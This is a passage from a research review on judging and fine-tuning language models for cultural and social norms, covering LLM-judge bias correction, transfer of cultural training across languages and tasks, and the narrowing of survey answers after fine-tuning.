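An LLM judge can agree closely with people and still give the wrong overall result if its mistakes all favor the same model. Suppose people prefer two models equally often. The judge makes the same choice as people on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10% it always picks the fine-tuned model. Its kappa is 0.80, which many researchers would call excellent. On 1,000 pairs, it gives the fine-tuned model a win rate of 60%, with an interval of 57% to 63%, although the model's win rate among people is 50%. Adding more pairs would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

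In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false positive about 37% of the time, compared with the 5% that the tests are supposed to allow. Arawjo therefore advises against running statistical tests on an LLM judge's raw scores, however high the agreement, and recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. People judge a random sample of the pairs, and researchers use the sample to estimate and remove the judge's average error. In its simplest form:

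corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

For example, an LLM judge might pick the fine-tuned model on 60% of 1,000 pairs. On a random 200 of those pairs, the judge picks it 61% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time, so the corrected rate is 60 + (52 − 61) = 51%. If the judge and people disagree on 20 of the 200 pairs, the 95% interval is about 46% to 56%. The 200 human votes alone would give 45% to 59%. Adding the judge's choices narrows the interval about as much as doubling the number of human votes would.

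The correction can also reveal a difference that the judge missed. In a demonstration by Arawjo with simulated data, an LLM judge scored two versions of written feedback out of 25. The plainer version was truly 1.5 points better, but it was also shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores, so it found almost no difference between the two. Yet its agreement with human scores was high, at 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After correction with 15 human-scored items per version, the estimated gain was 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. A judge could underrate a model that had learned to keep small apologies short for the same reason.

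Arawjo suggests 30 or more human-judged items per condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. Researchers must pick these items at random and must not have used them to adjust the judge's prompt. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, an LLM judge is worth using if its kappa with human judges is about 0.6 or more, and not worth using below about 0.4.

The correction moves the result towards the verdicts of the people who voted, so it matters who they are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an LLM judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts'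 ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Even when the members of a panel agree closely with each other, another panel may therefore disagree with them.

### A reporting checklist

Arawjo's paper includes a checklist for studies that combine human and LLM judges. Adapted to an A/B test of social norms, and extended to cover the problems above, it would have researchers report:

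- the number of openings, continuations per opening, judges and votes, with the raw counts of wins, losses and ties
- the interval around each rate, the method behind it, and whether it allows for several votes on one opening
- every comparison they ran, including those that showed no difference, and any correction for their number
- the smallest advantage the test could detect with 80% power, worked out before the test
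- separate results for two-way and three-way choices
- the four counts behind each kappa between people and the LLM judge, for each language, with the agreement between people beside it
- for ratings, the number of scores behind each average, the average difference between people and the judge, and the correlation within each type of dialogue
- how they recruited the human judges, and the judges' ages, regions and experience of the culture
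- the LLM judge's exact version and prompt, and how they ordered the continuations
- how they chose the openings that people judged, and the LLM judge's rate before and after correction

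## Evidence on transfer between languages and cultures

Nobody appears to have trained a model on norm dialogues in one language and tested it on open conversation in another. A search for such a test found only NormGenesis, whose models continued conversations in languages they had been trained on. The nearest evidence comes from quiz questions, text classification and ratings of single answers. In these tests, training on one country or language often improves results on another, though some of the gains probably reflect skill at the test more than knowledge of a culture.

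### Twelve examples from one Arab country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples from one Arab country help a model with the customs of others. The researchers used ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 statements from 13 countries. Each statement has one correct and two incorrect endings. In an Algerian example, a mother makes a dessert as a good omen after a success, and the endings mention date cookies, drinks and *khfaf*, a fried pastry. For each country, the researchers chose twelve examples, usually one per topic, and kept 90% of the statements for testing.

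The models were scored in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model is given all three endings and picks one. In the completion test, the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct ending. Random guessing would score about 33% on either test.

The simplest way to use the twelve examples was to put them in the prompt. The alternative was DITTO (Demonstration-based Iterative Task Tuning Optimization), a light training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The model first trains on the twelve correct answers in the ordinary way. It then writes its own answers to the same questions and learns to prefer the correct answer, y⁺, to its own, y⁻, by lowering

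−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here x is the question, p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β limits how far p drifts from p₀. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the model's own answer. This formula is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

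DITTO adds new answers from the model every ten training steps, so the model keeps learning from its latest mistakes. About 70% of the comparisons pair a correct answer with one from the current model, and 20% pair a correct answer with one from an earlier version. The other 10% pair a later version's answer with an earlier version's, on the assumption that the later one is better. Twelve examples can therefore produce many comparisons.

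The table shows each model's score without examples and its average gain in percentage points over all 13 source countries.

| Model | Multiple choice: score without examples | Gain, examples in prompt | Gain, DITTO | Completion: score without examples | Gain, examples in prompt | Gain, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 | 32.9% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 | 32.5% | +3.2 | +0.7 |
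| ALLaM-7B | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 | 36.4% | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| SILMA-9B | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 | 32.4% | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The models that made large gains had started with low multiple-choice scores. Gemma started at about the level of random guessing. ALLaM and SILMA, both built for Arabic, started at around 70% and gained about one point at most, while Qwen rose to 69% with either method. A model that knew many of the customs but handled multiple-choice questions badly would improve in the same way once it saw how to answer them.

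On multiple choice, examples from the test country helped only slightly more than examples from other countries. The gap should be larger if the examples mainly taught customs. In Almheiri and colleagues' country-by-country results, Qwen gained an average of 17.9 points with examples from the test country in its prompt and 17.6 with examples from other countries. With DITTO, the gains were 17.7 and 17.5.

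The completion test gives a different picture when the examples are in the prompt:

| Model | Gain with examples from the test country | Gain with examples from other Arab countries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.8 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| ALLaM-7B | +5.3 | +3.4 |
| SILMA-9B | +2.3 | +1.2 |

In all four models, examples from the test country worked better than examples from other countries, which is the study's best sign that something specific to a country matters. By the carry-over measure defined earlier, about 0.5 to 0.6 of the gain remained when the examples came from another country. This advantage might not be purely cultural, because examples from one country may share a writer or favourite phrases with that country's test questions. With DITTO, Qwen's completion score barely changed whichever country the examples came from.

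It is hard to tell from these results which countries' examples transfer best, because the gains depend so much on which examples are chosen. Gemma, trained with DITTO, gained 7.2 points on multiple choice from Lebanese examples on twelve topics, but 32.0 points when all twelve examples were about food. The distance between countries' capitals also predicted gains poorly, with average correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.13.

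### Examples from Indonesia and the United States

Almheiri and colleagues then gave Qwen and ALLaM twelve examples from either the United States or one Indonesian province (Aceh or Papua) and tested both models on the Arab statements. All scores are percentages.

| Test, model and method | No examples | Arab average | US | Aceh | Papua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen, prompt | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
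| Multiple choice, Qwen, DITTO | 51.7 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Multiple choice, ALLaM, prompt | 69.9 | 55.0 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Multiple choice, ALLaM, DITTO | 69.9 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Completion, Qwen, prompt | 32.9 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Completion, Qwen, DITTO | 32.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Completion, ALLaM, prompt | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| Completion, ALLaM, DITTO | 36.4 | 35.1 | 38.9 | 37.3 | 36.4 |

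On multiple choice, the foreign examples worked about as well as the Arab ones for Qwen and better for ALLaM. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense transfers even between distant cultures. They suggest that the US examples helped because seven of the twelve were compatible with Arab values. But twelve questions about American life can't contain much information about Algerian desserts, so the model probably learned from them how to approach such questions. Twelve multiple-choice questions about chemistry would test this. If they also raised Qwen's score to 69%, the improvement would not depend on cultural content. Attia and colleagues found that grammar questions helped more on a test of Arab cultural common sense than cultural material did.

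On the completion task with examples in the prompt, the Arab average was 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than every foreign result. With DITTO, US examples did best for both models. These differences are small given that each score, based on about 2,900 test questions, has a margin of error of nearly two points. Most of the Qwen scores are also close to random guessing. The prompt results fit the idea that examples from nearby cultures help a little more, but the DITTO results don't.

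Neither test requires the model to write anything longer than an answer, and Almheiri and colleagues leave dialogue and other open-ended tasks for later work. The study is relevant to the NormGenesis method mainly because it shows that a gain on a new culture can come from practice with the format.

### CARE and native speakers' preferences

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) uses material closer to conversation. It has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, mostly about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, with 31,700 answers by people and language models. Social norms are one of five categories. Native speakers rated nine models' answers to each question from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Some questions came from speakers who had lived abroad and searched social media for posts about culture shock, a good way to find customs that people at home take for granted.

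Guo and colleagues kept 150 questions per language for testing, which left 1,513 in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese for training. They trained with DPO, using the best-rated answer to each question as the preferred answer and the worst-rated as the rejected one. GPT-4o then scored the models' new answers from 1 to 10 against a human reference answer.

| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arabic, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
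|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The average gain was 0.48 points in Chinese, 0.45 in Arabic and 0.22 in Japanese. Scores on social norms rose in all twelve cases, by 0.03 to 0.83 points. Each of those scores comes from only 30 questions, but it is encouraging that they all rose.

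Some of the improvement came from preference training in general. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on UltraFeedback, a general preference set translated into Chinese, its Chinese score rose to 7.55, a gain about four fifths as large as the one from CARE. In Arabic, UltraFeedback helped Llama as much as CARE did. But UltraFeedback slightly lowered Gemma's Chinese score, while CARE raised it by 0.4, so the cultural content sometimes made a clear difference.

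The training method mattered even more. When Guo and colleagues trained on CARE's answers by ordinary fine-tuning, as in NormGenesis, Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40 and Gemma's Japanese score fell from 5.09 to 3.49. General instruction data lowered both scores similarly, so the cultural content probably didn't cause the drops. Good cultural data can evidently make a model worse if training replaces better behavior the model already had.

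Guo and colleagues tested whether training on data about one culture carries over to another when the language stays the same. They trained Llama3.1-8B on sets of answer pairs of equal size, which were all about the native culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. For example, a model could be trained on Chinese-language answers about Germany and then tested on questions about China. They report that foreign pairs alone led to lower scores on the native culture, and that the mixture did best.

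The quoted scores rise from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, but the paper attributes this rise to adding native pairs in one place and to mixing in another. The untuned model scored 3.78 in Chinese and 3.30 in Arabic in the main test. If the lower scores come from training on foreign pairs alone, that training would have given most of the possible gain in Chinese but lowered the score in Arabic. With 150 questions, the Chinese rise of 0.18 points could also easily be chance.

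### Interference between cultures

Training on several cultures at once could help a model, as it seems to have done in CARE, or confuse it. The risk of confusion is greatest under concept shift, as with replies to compliments. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that cultures do interfere with each other, and propose a system called CultureManager to prevent it.

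The baseline models were Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on answers to 50 questions from the World Values Survey, either from one culture or from all five in the study. Other models were fine-tuned on a larger version of this data, with about 1,000 examples per culture. Each language had two test tasks, in which the model had to answer "1" if a sentence had a problem such as hate speech, offensive language, gender bias or spam, and "0" if it didn't. The table gives average F1 as a percentage.

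| Language of the tasks | Untuned | Survey answers, one culture | Survey answers, five cultures | Larger data, one culture | Larger data, five cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |

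With the original survey answers, adding four more cultures lowered the average in every language except Chinese. With the larger data, it raised the average in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on true-or-false questions from CulturalBench about China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. Across both benchmarks and both kinds of data, adding cultures helped in nine of twenty comparisons and hurt in eleven, about what would be expected if it made no consistent difference.

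F1 for abusive language in Turkish fell from 63.0 to 48.3, and F1 for offensive language in Arabic fell from 52.8 to 42.4. Both losses are well above the variation between repeated runs, which was only a few points. The gains are hard to interpret. In Chinese, fine-tuning on the larger five-culture data raised F1 for gender bias from 17.0 to 35.5, but the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 15 points, and F1 for spam fell from 46.6 to 37.3.

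Part of the change in scores, including the fall in Chinese from 30.0 to 23.0, could come from a shift in which digit the model prefers. The survey data also trains the model to answer with a single digit. If F1 measures only how well a model finds the problem sentences, as the scores of exactly zero for some methods suggest, a model can improve its score by answering "1" more often. In the Chinese spam data, 482 of 1,000 messages are spam, so a model that always answered "1" would get an F1 of 65.0, higher than any method in the study.

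Training on five cultures also uses five times as much data as training on one, so the comparison changes the amount of training as well as its content. A better control would replace the data from the other four cultures with the same number of examples on a neutral subject. If the Turkish score still fell, the conflict between cultures would not be the cause.

CultureManager trains a separate set of added weights for each culture. The untuned model predicts which culture each text belongs to, and the system switches on the matching weights. This gave the highest average of all methods in four of the five languages, but it also used training examples written specifically for the test tasks, which the survey-trained models lacked. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues pooled these examples to train a single model, performance dropped sharply. This is their clearest evidence for interference between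 cultures, but each culture had its own tasks, so the drop may have come from mixing tasks such as spam detection and stereotype detection rather than from mixing Turkish and Spanish norms.

Survey training may also help only weaker models. Training on Arab survey answers raised the smaller model's Arabic average by 12 points but lowered the larger Llama-3.3-70B's from 65.1 to 63.3. These averages also do not show whether a model's answers have become less diverse, as *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found after cultural fine-tuning.

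A simpler way to limit confusion is to label each training example with its culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, adding such labels raised accuracy on NormAd by 8 percentage points compared with training on the same data without them. For NormGenesis dialogues, a line such as "This conversation takes place in South Korea" would serve as the label and take almost no effort to try.

### Training in one language and testing in another

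Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B on moral dilemmas in each of six languages (Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish) and tested every version in all six. Each dilemma describes a situation and a character's values, and the model classifies an action as acceptable to that character, unacceptable or ambiguous. They trained the model on its own reasoning from cases it had answered correctly.

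Training in Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, while training in Chinese raised it by 0.8 and training in Hindi by 2.1. As a fraction of the gain from Korean training, the carry-over into Korean was about 0.08 from Chinese and 0.21 from Hindi. Training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4 points, but the same ratio isn't meaningful for Chinese because training in Chinese lowered that score too.

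Lee and colleagues conclude that similar grammar helps transfer and similar culture doesn't. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, while Korea and China share a Confucian tradition. Their conclusion is a lot to infer from one small model and six languages. They attribute the limited transfer between Chinese and both English and Spanish to the different script, since all three languages have the same basic word order, but Korean and Hindi also have different scripts. The dilemmas are also a weak test of culture because the right answer depends on the character's stated values, regardless of what people in the reader's country would think.

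Culture seems to matter more when a task depends on what people mean by their words. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* (2026) analysed more than 300 training runs in which a model learned to recognise positive and negative opinions in one language and was tested in another. Greater cultural distance predicted worse transfer even after controlling for other factors. *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) found that measures of cultural similarity helped to choose a good training language for sentiment analysis but not for analysing grammar. Judging an apology is more like judging sentiment than parsing a sentence, so the sentiment results are probably the better guide to dialogues annotated for norms.

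The evidence on hate speech is similarly mixed. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), detectors trained in another language sometimes matched or beat detectors trained in the test language. Shared cultural cues seemed to help transfer, while expressions specific to one culture seemed to hinder it. Norm dialogues contain both kinds of material. An explanation for being late makes sense in many languages, but the Chinese phrase *bùgǎndāng* has no everyday English equivalent.

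The closest results for longer answers measure general quality. *CroCo* (2026) applied DPO to pairs of a model's own outputs, then compared the tuned and untuned models on open-ended prompts, adjusting for length. The tuned EuroLLM-9B outperformed the untuned one in Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish, which *CroCo* presents as generalisation to languages with little training data. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in one of eleven languages at a time, using a form of reinforcement learning, and found that much of the improvement carried over to the other languages. English was often not the best language to train in; for two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages.

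These are good reasons to expect some carry-over from norm dialogues, at least in clarity and helpfulness. They don't show that manners would also carry over, or that those manners would be right for the other language. For example, a model can become more helpful in Welsh without learning anything about how Welsh speakers apologise.

Researchers often translate the training data to get around the problem, but this changes what they can conclude from a study. According to *CAPO* (2025), most earlier methods for transferring preferences between languages rely on translation and often carry over the source language's biases. For example, a model trained on Korean translations of the American NormGenesis dialogues would learn the American norm that people need not bow to their elders.

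### Unequal transfer in the two directions

Cultural knowledge doesn't always transfer equally well in both directions between two languages. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied this with small models whose training data they fully controlled. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on English Wikipedia, then continued its training in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian. One version trained on sentences placed next to their translations, which helps a model connect two languages. The other trained on the same sentences scattered through the data. Both versions therefore had the same amount of training in the new language, so the difference between their scores on questions about the culture estimates how much knowledge transferred.

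Knowledge about Korean and Han Chinese culture passed in both directions between English and the local language. Knowledge about Tibetan and Mongolian culture passed from the local language into English, but little passed from English into the local language. Zhang, Liao and Feng attribute the difference to how often each piece of knowledge appears in the training text. Relative to the size of each collection, documents containing the tested facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as common in the Tibetan text as in the English text. For Han Chinese culture, the rates in the Chinese and English text were nearly equal. Facts that passed from English into another language appeared an average of 9.0 times in the English text, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested.

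If norms behave like these facts, familiar Korean norms should transfer fairly easily between Korean and English, while customs that people rarely write about would tend to stay in one language. But the models were tiny by current standards, and they were tested with fill-in-the-blank questions about history and customs, which don't show whether a model that knows a custom would follow it in conversation.

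Studies of larger models also find that transfer is uneven and often limited. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), facts often transferred less well from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that most facts a model had learned in English remained inaccessible in Persian. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports very limited transfer of knowledge about countries, especially in open-source models.

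Transfer from fine-tuning is also uneven across languages. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) measured how light fine-tuning in one language changed scores in others. Training in Hindi or Bengali helped other languages about as much as training in most languages did, but Hindi and Bengali gained less from training in other languages. Spanish and Italian benefited much more from training in other languages than other languages did from training in Spanish or Italian.

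## Evidence on transfer to other tasks, and what is lost

Developers may want to use a culturally fine-tuned model for other tasks, such as advising users, answering questions about local customs or detecting insults. Studies of these uses report gains that are small on average but vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning may also make a model give nearly everyone the same answer, or perform worse on tasks unrelated to culture. Neither problem would necessarily lower the model's preference rate.

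### Fine-tuning on CultureConverse dialogues

Tan and colleagues made the CultureConverse dialogues by combining 348 user profiles with 420 everyday situations. Each profile specifies a region, identity, age group and gender. A language model turned each combination into a detailed scenario, drawing on Wikipedia passages and a list of 962 taboos. It then divided the scenario into three to five stages so the simulated user would reveal the circumstances gradually. In one Korean dialogue, a woman on Jeju Island lives with her child and her mother-in-law, who sometimes leaves outdoor shoes on the heated floor where the family sits. The woman wants to stop this without hurting her mother-in-law's feelings. The assistant suggests placing a basket by the door, then gives her a short, polite sentence to say in private.

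In the benchmark, the assistant sees only the chat and has to infer which customs matter. For the training data, GPT-5 mini played the assistant and was also given the user's background and goal, the relevant taboos and the criteria for a good answer. This produced 274,295 dialogues, and Tan and colleagues kept 27,860 that scored 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. That is about 23 times as many dialogues as in a NormGenesis training set.

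They used these dialogues to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and SEA-LION-v4-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages. GPT-5 mini scored each model before and after fine-tuning on 500 conversations in English and 500 in the users' local languages.

| Scale (1 to 5) | Llama, English | Llama, local languages | SEA-LION, English | SEA-LION, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.70 → 3.06 | 2.17 → 2.45 | 2.28 → 2.23 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
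| Honesty | 3.16 → 3.05 | 2.42 → 2.40 | 3.01 → 3.10 | 2.95 → 3.00 |
| Harmlessness | 3.23 → 3.19 | 2.78 → 2.80 | 3.19 → 3.30 | 3.14 → 3.19 |
| Average | 3.03 → 3.10 | 2.46 → 2.55 | 2.83 → 2.88 | 2.76 → 2.79 |

The averages rose by only 0.03 to 0.09 points, but they combine gains and losses. In English, Llama's responses became clearly more helpful but less honest. The training dialogues may have made them less honest. GPT-5 mini could give specific advice in those dialogues because it had information the user had not mentioned, and a model that imitates such advice without that information has to guess.

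Harmlessness, which includes respect for taboos, changed by between −0.04 and +0.11. The difference between two separate sets of 500 conversations has a margin of error of about 0.12 if the scores vary as much as GPT-5 mini's did in the main benchmark. Comparing each model's two versions conversation by conversation could narrow that margin, but for now there is little sign that either model became better at avoiding taboos. GPT-5 mini wrote and selected the training dialogues and also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from sounding more like GPT-5 mini.

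### Results on outside quizzes and classification tests

Tan and colleagues also tested both models on seven multiple-choice sets, mostly about local knowledge and values, and ten text-classification sets, mostly for detecting hateful or abusive language. The fine-tuning data contained neither format, so practice with the format can't explain these results, though it probably explains much of the improvement on ArabCulture. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on the multiple-choice sets and in macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) on the classification sets.

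| Test set | Country | Llama | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice** | | | |
| ThaiExam | Thailand | +3.01 | +2.30 |
| LoraxBench | Indonesia | +1.05 | +0.07 |
| KorNAT | South Korea | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| SOBACO | Japan | +0.67 | +0.25 |
| VMLU | Vietnam | +0.57 | +1.05 |
| IndoMMLU | Indonesia | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| SafetyBench | China | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| Average | | +0.88 | +0.52 |
| **Classification** | | | |
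| Toxicity-Small | Malaysia | +11.14 | −2.84 |
| HateThaiSent | Thailand | +7.45 | +1.34 |
| ViHSD | Vietnam | +3.73 | −0.02 |
| IndoDiscourse | Indonesia | +2.50 | −1.49 |
| Korean hate speech | South Korea | +1.97 | +4.42 |
| Tagalog profanity | Philippines | +0.96 | +2.55 |
| SGHateCheck | Singapore | −0.04 | +0.47 |
| COLDataset | China | −0.41 | +0.60 |
| MLHSD | Indonesia | −0.46 | +2.68 |
| HateM | Malaysia | −1.96 | +0.21 |
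| Average | | +2.49 | +0.80 |

A few test sets account for much of the gain. ThaiExam has only 565 questions, so Llama's three-point gain amounts to 17 more correct answers. Without ThaiExam, the average multiple-choice gain is 0.5 points for Llama and 0.2 for SEA-LION. In classification, Toxicity-Small and HateThaiSent account for three quarters of Llama's total gain. Toxicity-Small is in Malay, but Llama's score fell on HateM, another Malay set, so Llama doesn't seem to have become better at recognizing what Malay speakers find offensive.

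SEA-LION's classification scores also started extremely low, averaging 16%, with a low of 3.5% on HateM. In a test with two equally common categories, a model that gave every text the same label would score 33%. SEA-LION probably often failed to give a usable label, and its small gain could mean only that it failed slightly less often.

In a similar experiment, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (*From Surveys to Narratives*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers to the World Values Survey and had it classify offensive texts in ten languages. In the version without instruction training, average F1 rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, while the share of unusable answers fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. They conclude that the model got better at following instructions, but not necessarily at understanding cultural values. Counting unusable answers before and after fine-tuning would show whether the same is true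 of the CultureConverse models.

Tan and colleagues call these gains "modest" and a "proof of feasibility", rather than evidence of "large or consistent improvements". The effects may be small partly because both models were trained for a single pass over the data at a very low learning rate. The comparison also has no control, such as the same models fine-tuned on equally many ordinary help dialogues, so the gains may not be due to the cultural content.

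### Role-played conversations and survey answers

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, did include such controls. Their training data resembles norm dialogues more closely than CultureConverse does, because it shows people talking to each other. Llama-3.1-70B generated both characters' lines in scenes set in Britain, China, Germany, Japan or Mexico, and each character had a private goal. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, which left 509.

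Each turn also came with a one-sentence note on the speaker's intention and, where relevant, the cultural expectation behind it. In one Chinese scene, a security guard offers to walk an older tourist to the restroom, and the note describes this as a customary courtesy towards older people. The models learned to write these notes and to continue the conversations, speaking as each character in turn.

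The test was very different from the training. Each model answered 44 questions on social values and norms from the World Values Survey while playing 1,000 real respondents per country, given details of their background. Liu and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same answer as the respondent, and how far its answers for a whole country diverged from the real ones:

divergence = Σ P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k))

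P(k) is the share of the model's answers that chose option k, and Q(k) is the share among people. The divergence is averaged over the questions, and 0 means a perfect match. For example, a model that always gave the answer chosen by 60% of people would have a divergence of 0.51, using natural logarithms.

| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on | Divergence | Same answer as the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.601 | 31.6% |
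| Conversations and notes on intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Notes on intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Single mathematics questions | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Mathematics dialogues | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Longer mathematics dialogues | 0.604 | 31.6% |
| Factual dialogues based on Wikipedia | 0.601 | 32.4% |
| Role-played talk about cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% |

The full method clearly beat every control, which is good evidence that something in the social material mattered. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model could also improve by becoming more willing to play a character. That probably doesn't explain the gain, because role-played talk about festivals and food should have increased that willingness too, and it didn't help.

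The conversations alone, which are the closest match to the NormGenesis training, reduced divergence by 0.031, about a third of the full method's reduction. The shorter mathematics dialogues achieved nearly two thirds of that 0.031 reduction. Adding the notes produced most of the full method's reduction, but it also gave the model more to train on. NormGenesis includes a similar one-sentence justification for every label, so researchers could easily test whether training on those helps too.

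The size of the gain depended heavily on the model. Divergence fell in six of the seven models, but by no more than 0.043 in any except Llama-3.1-8B. It rose in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.482 to 0.488. Qwen was the best of the seven before training, and its untuned version still matched people better than the fine-tuned Llama did. The training conversations were in English, but average results also improved when the models answered translated questions in Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. This is some evidence that the effect carries over to other languages, at least for survey answers.

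### A narrower range of answers

A model can match people better on average while telling them apart less well. *Aligned but Flattened* measures both. Six models played survey respondents from 14 countries, before and after fine-tuning on real answers to the World Values Survey. Two answers a and b to the same question have a similarity of

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (number of options − 1)

if the options form a scale. Otherwise, S is 1 for the same answer and 0 for different ones. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it is playing. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers when it plays people from different countries. A model that ignored the person's background would therefore have a diversity of zero.

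Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell in all of them:

| Model | Diversity | Options used per question | Answers that match the most common human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 41% → 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.1 → 1.5 | 41% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 1.7 | 42% → 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.6 → 1.2 | 40% → 55% |
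| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 | 41% → 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.4 → 1.4 | 39% → 52% |
| People | 37.9 | 3.6 | 50% |

For nearly every question, most fine-tuned models gave the same answer whichever persona they were playing. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Always answering "trust somewhat" would have given better alignment, because average similarity is highest at a point on the scale that more than half of respondents chose.

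The human figure of 37.9 is too high a target for this test because the models ran at temperature zero, so they always gave their most likely answer. A person's age, class and country predict their opinions only loosely, and the best single guess is often the same for many people. Even a perfect model of public opinion would therefore score below 37.9. But the untuned models also ran at temperature zero and varied much more, so fine-tuning did narrow the answers. Some of the lost variety may have been inaccurate, since a model can also vary its answers by following stereotypes.

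People with unusual views could lose the most. *Aligned but Flattened* examines the group of Nigerians that the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, three models matched this group better and three matched it worse, with Qwen2.5-7B's score dropping from 51.5 to 37.6. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, all six did worse. The risk is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the evidence covers only one group and the results are mixed.

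*Aligned but Flattened* attributes the loss to a "low-rank bias". The rank of a set of internal states is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. On this account, pretraining fixes most of the model's internal structure, and fine-tuning can change it in only a few directions. Strong signals, such as the majority's answer, use up those directions, and finer distinctions between groups disappear.

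To look for this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the untuned model's pool were also in the fine-tuned model's pool. In most models, the number of new neurons was less than half the size of the original pool. This fits the theory, but the cause could run the other way, since a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons. The paper says that the analysis is not a rigorous causal test. A more direct test would be to vary the rank of the weight changes during training and check whether diversity rises with it.

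### How a less varied model can win more comparisons

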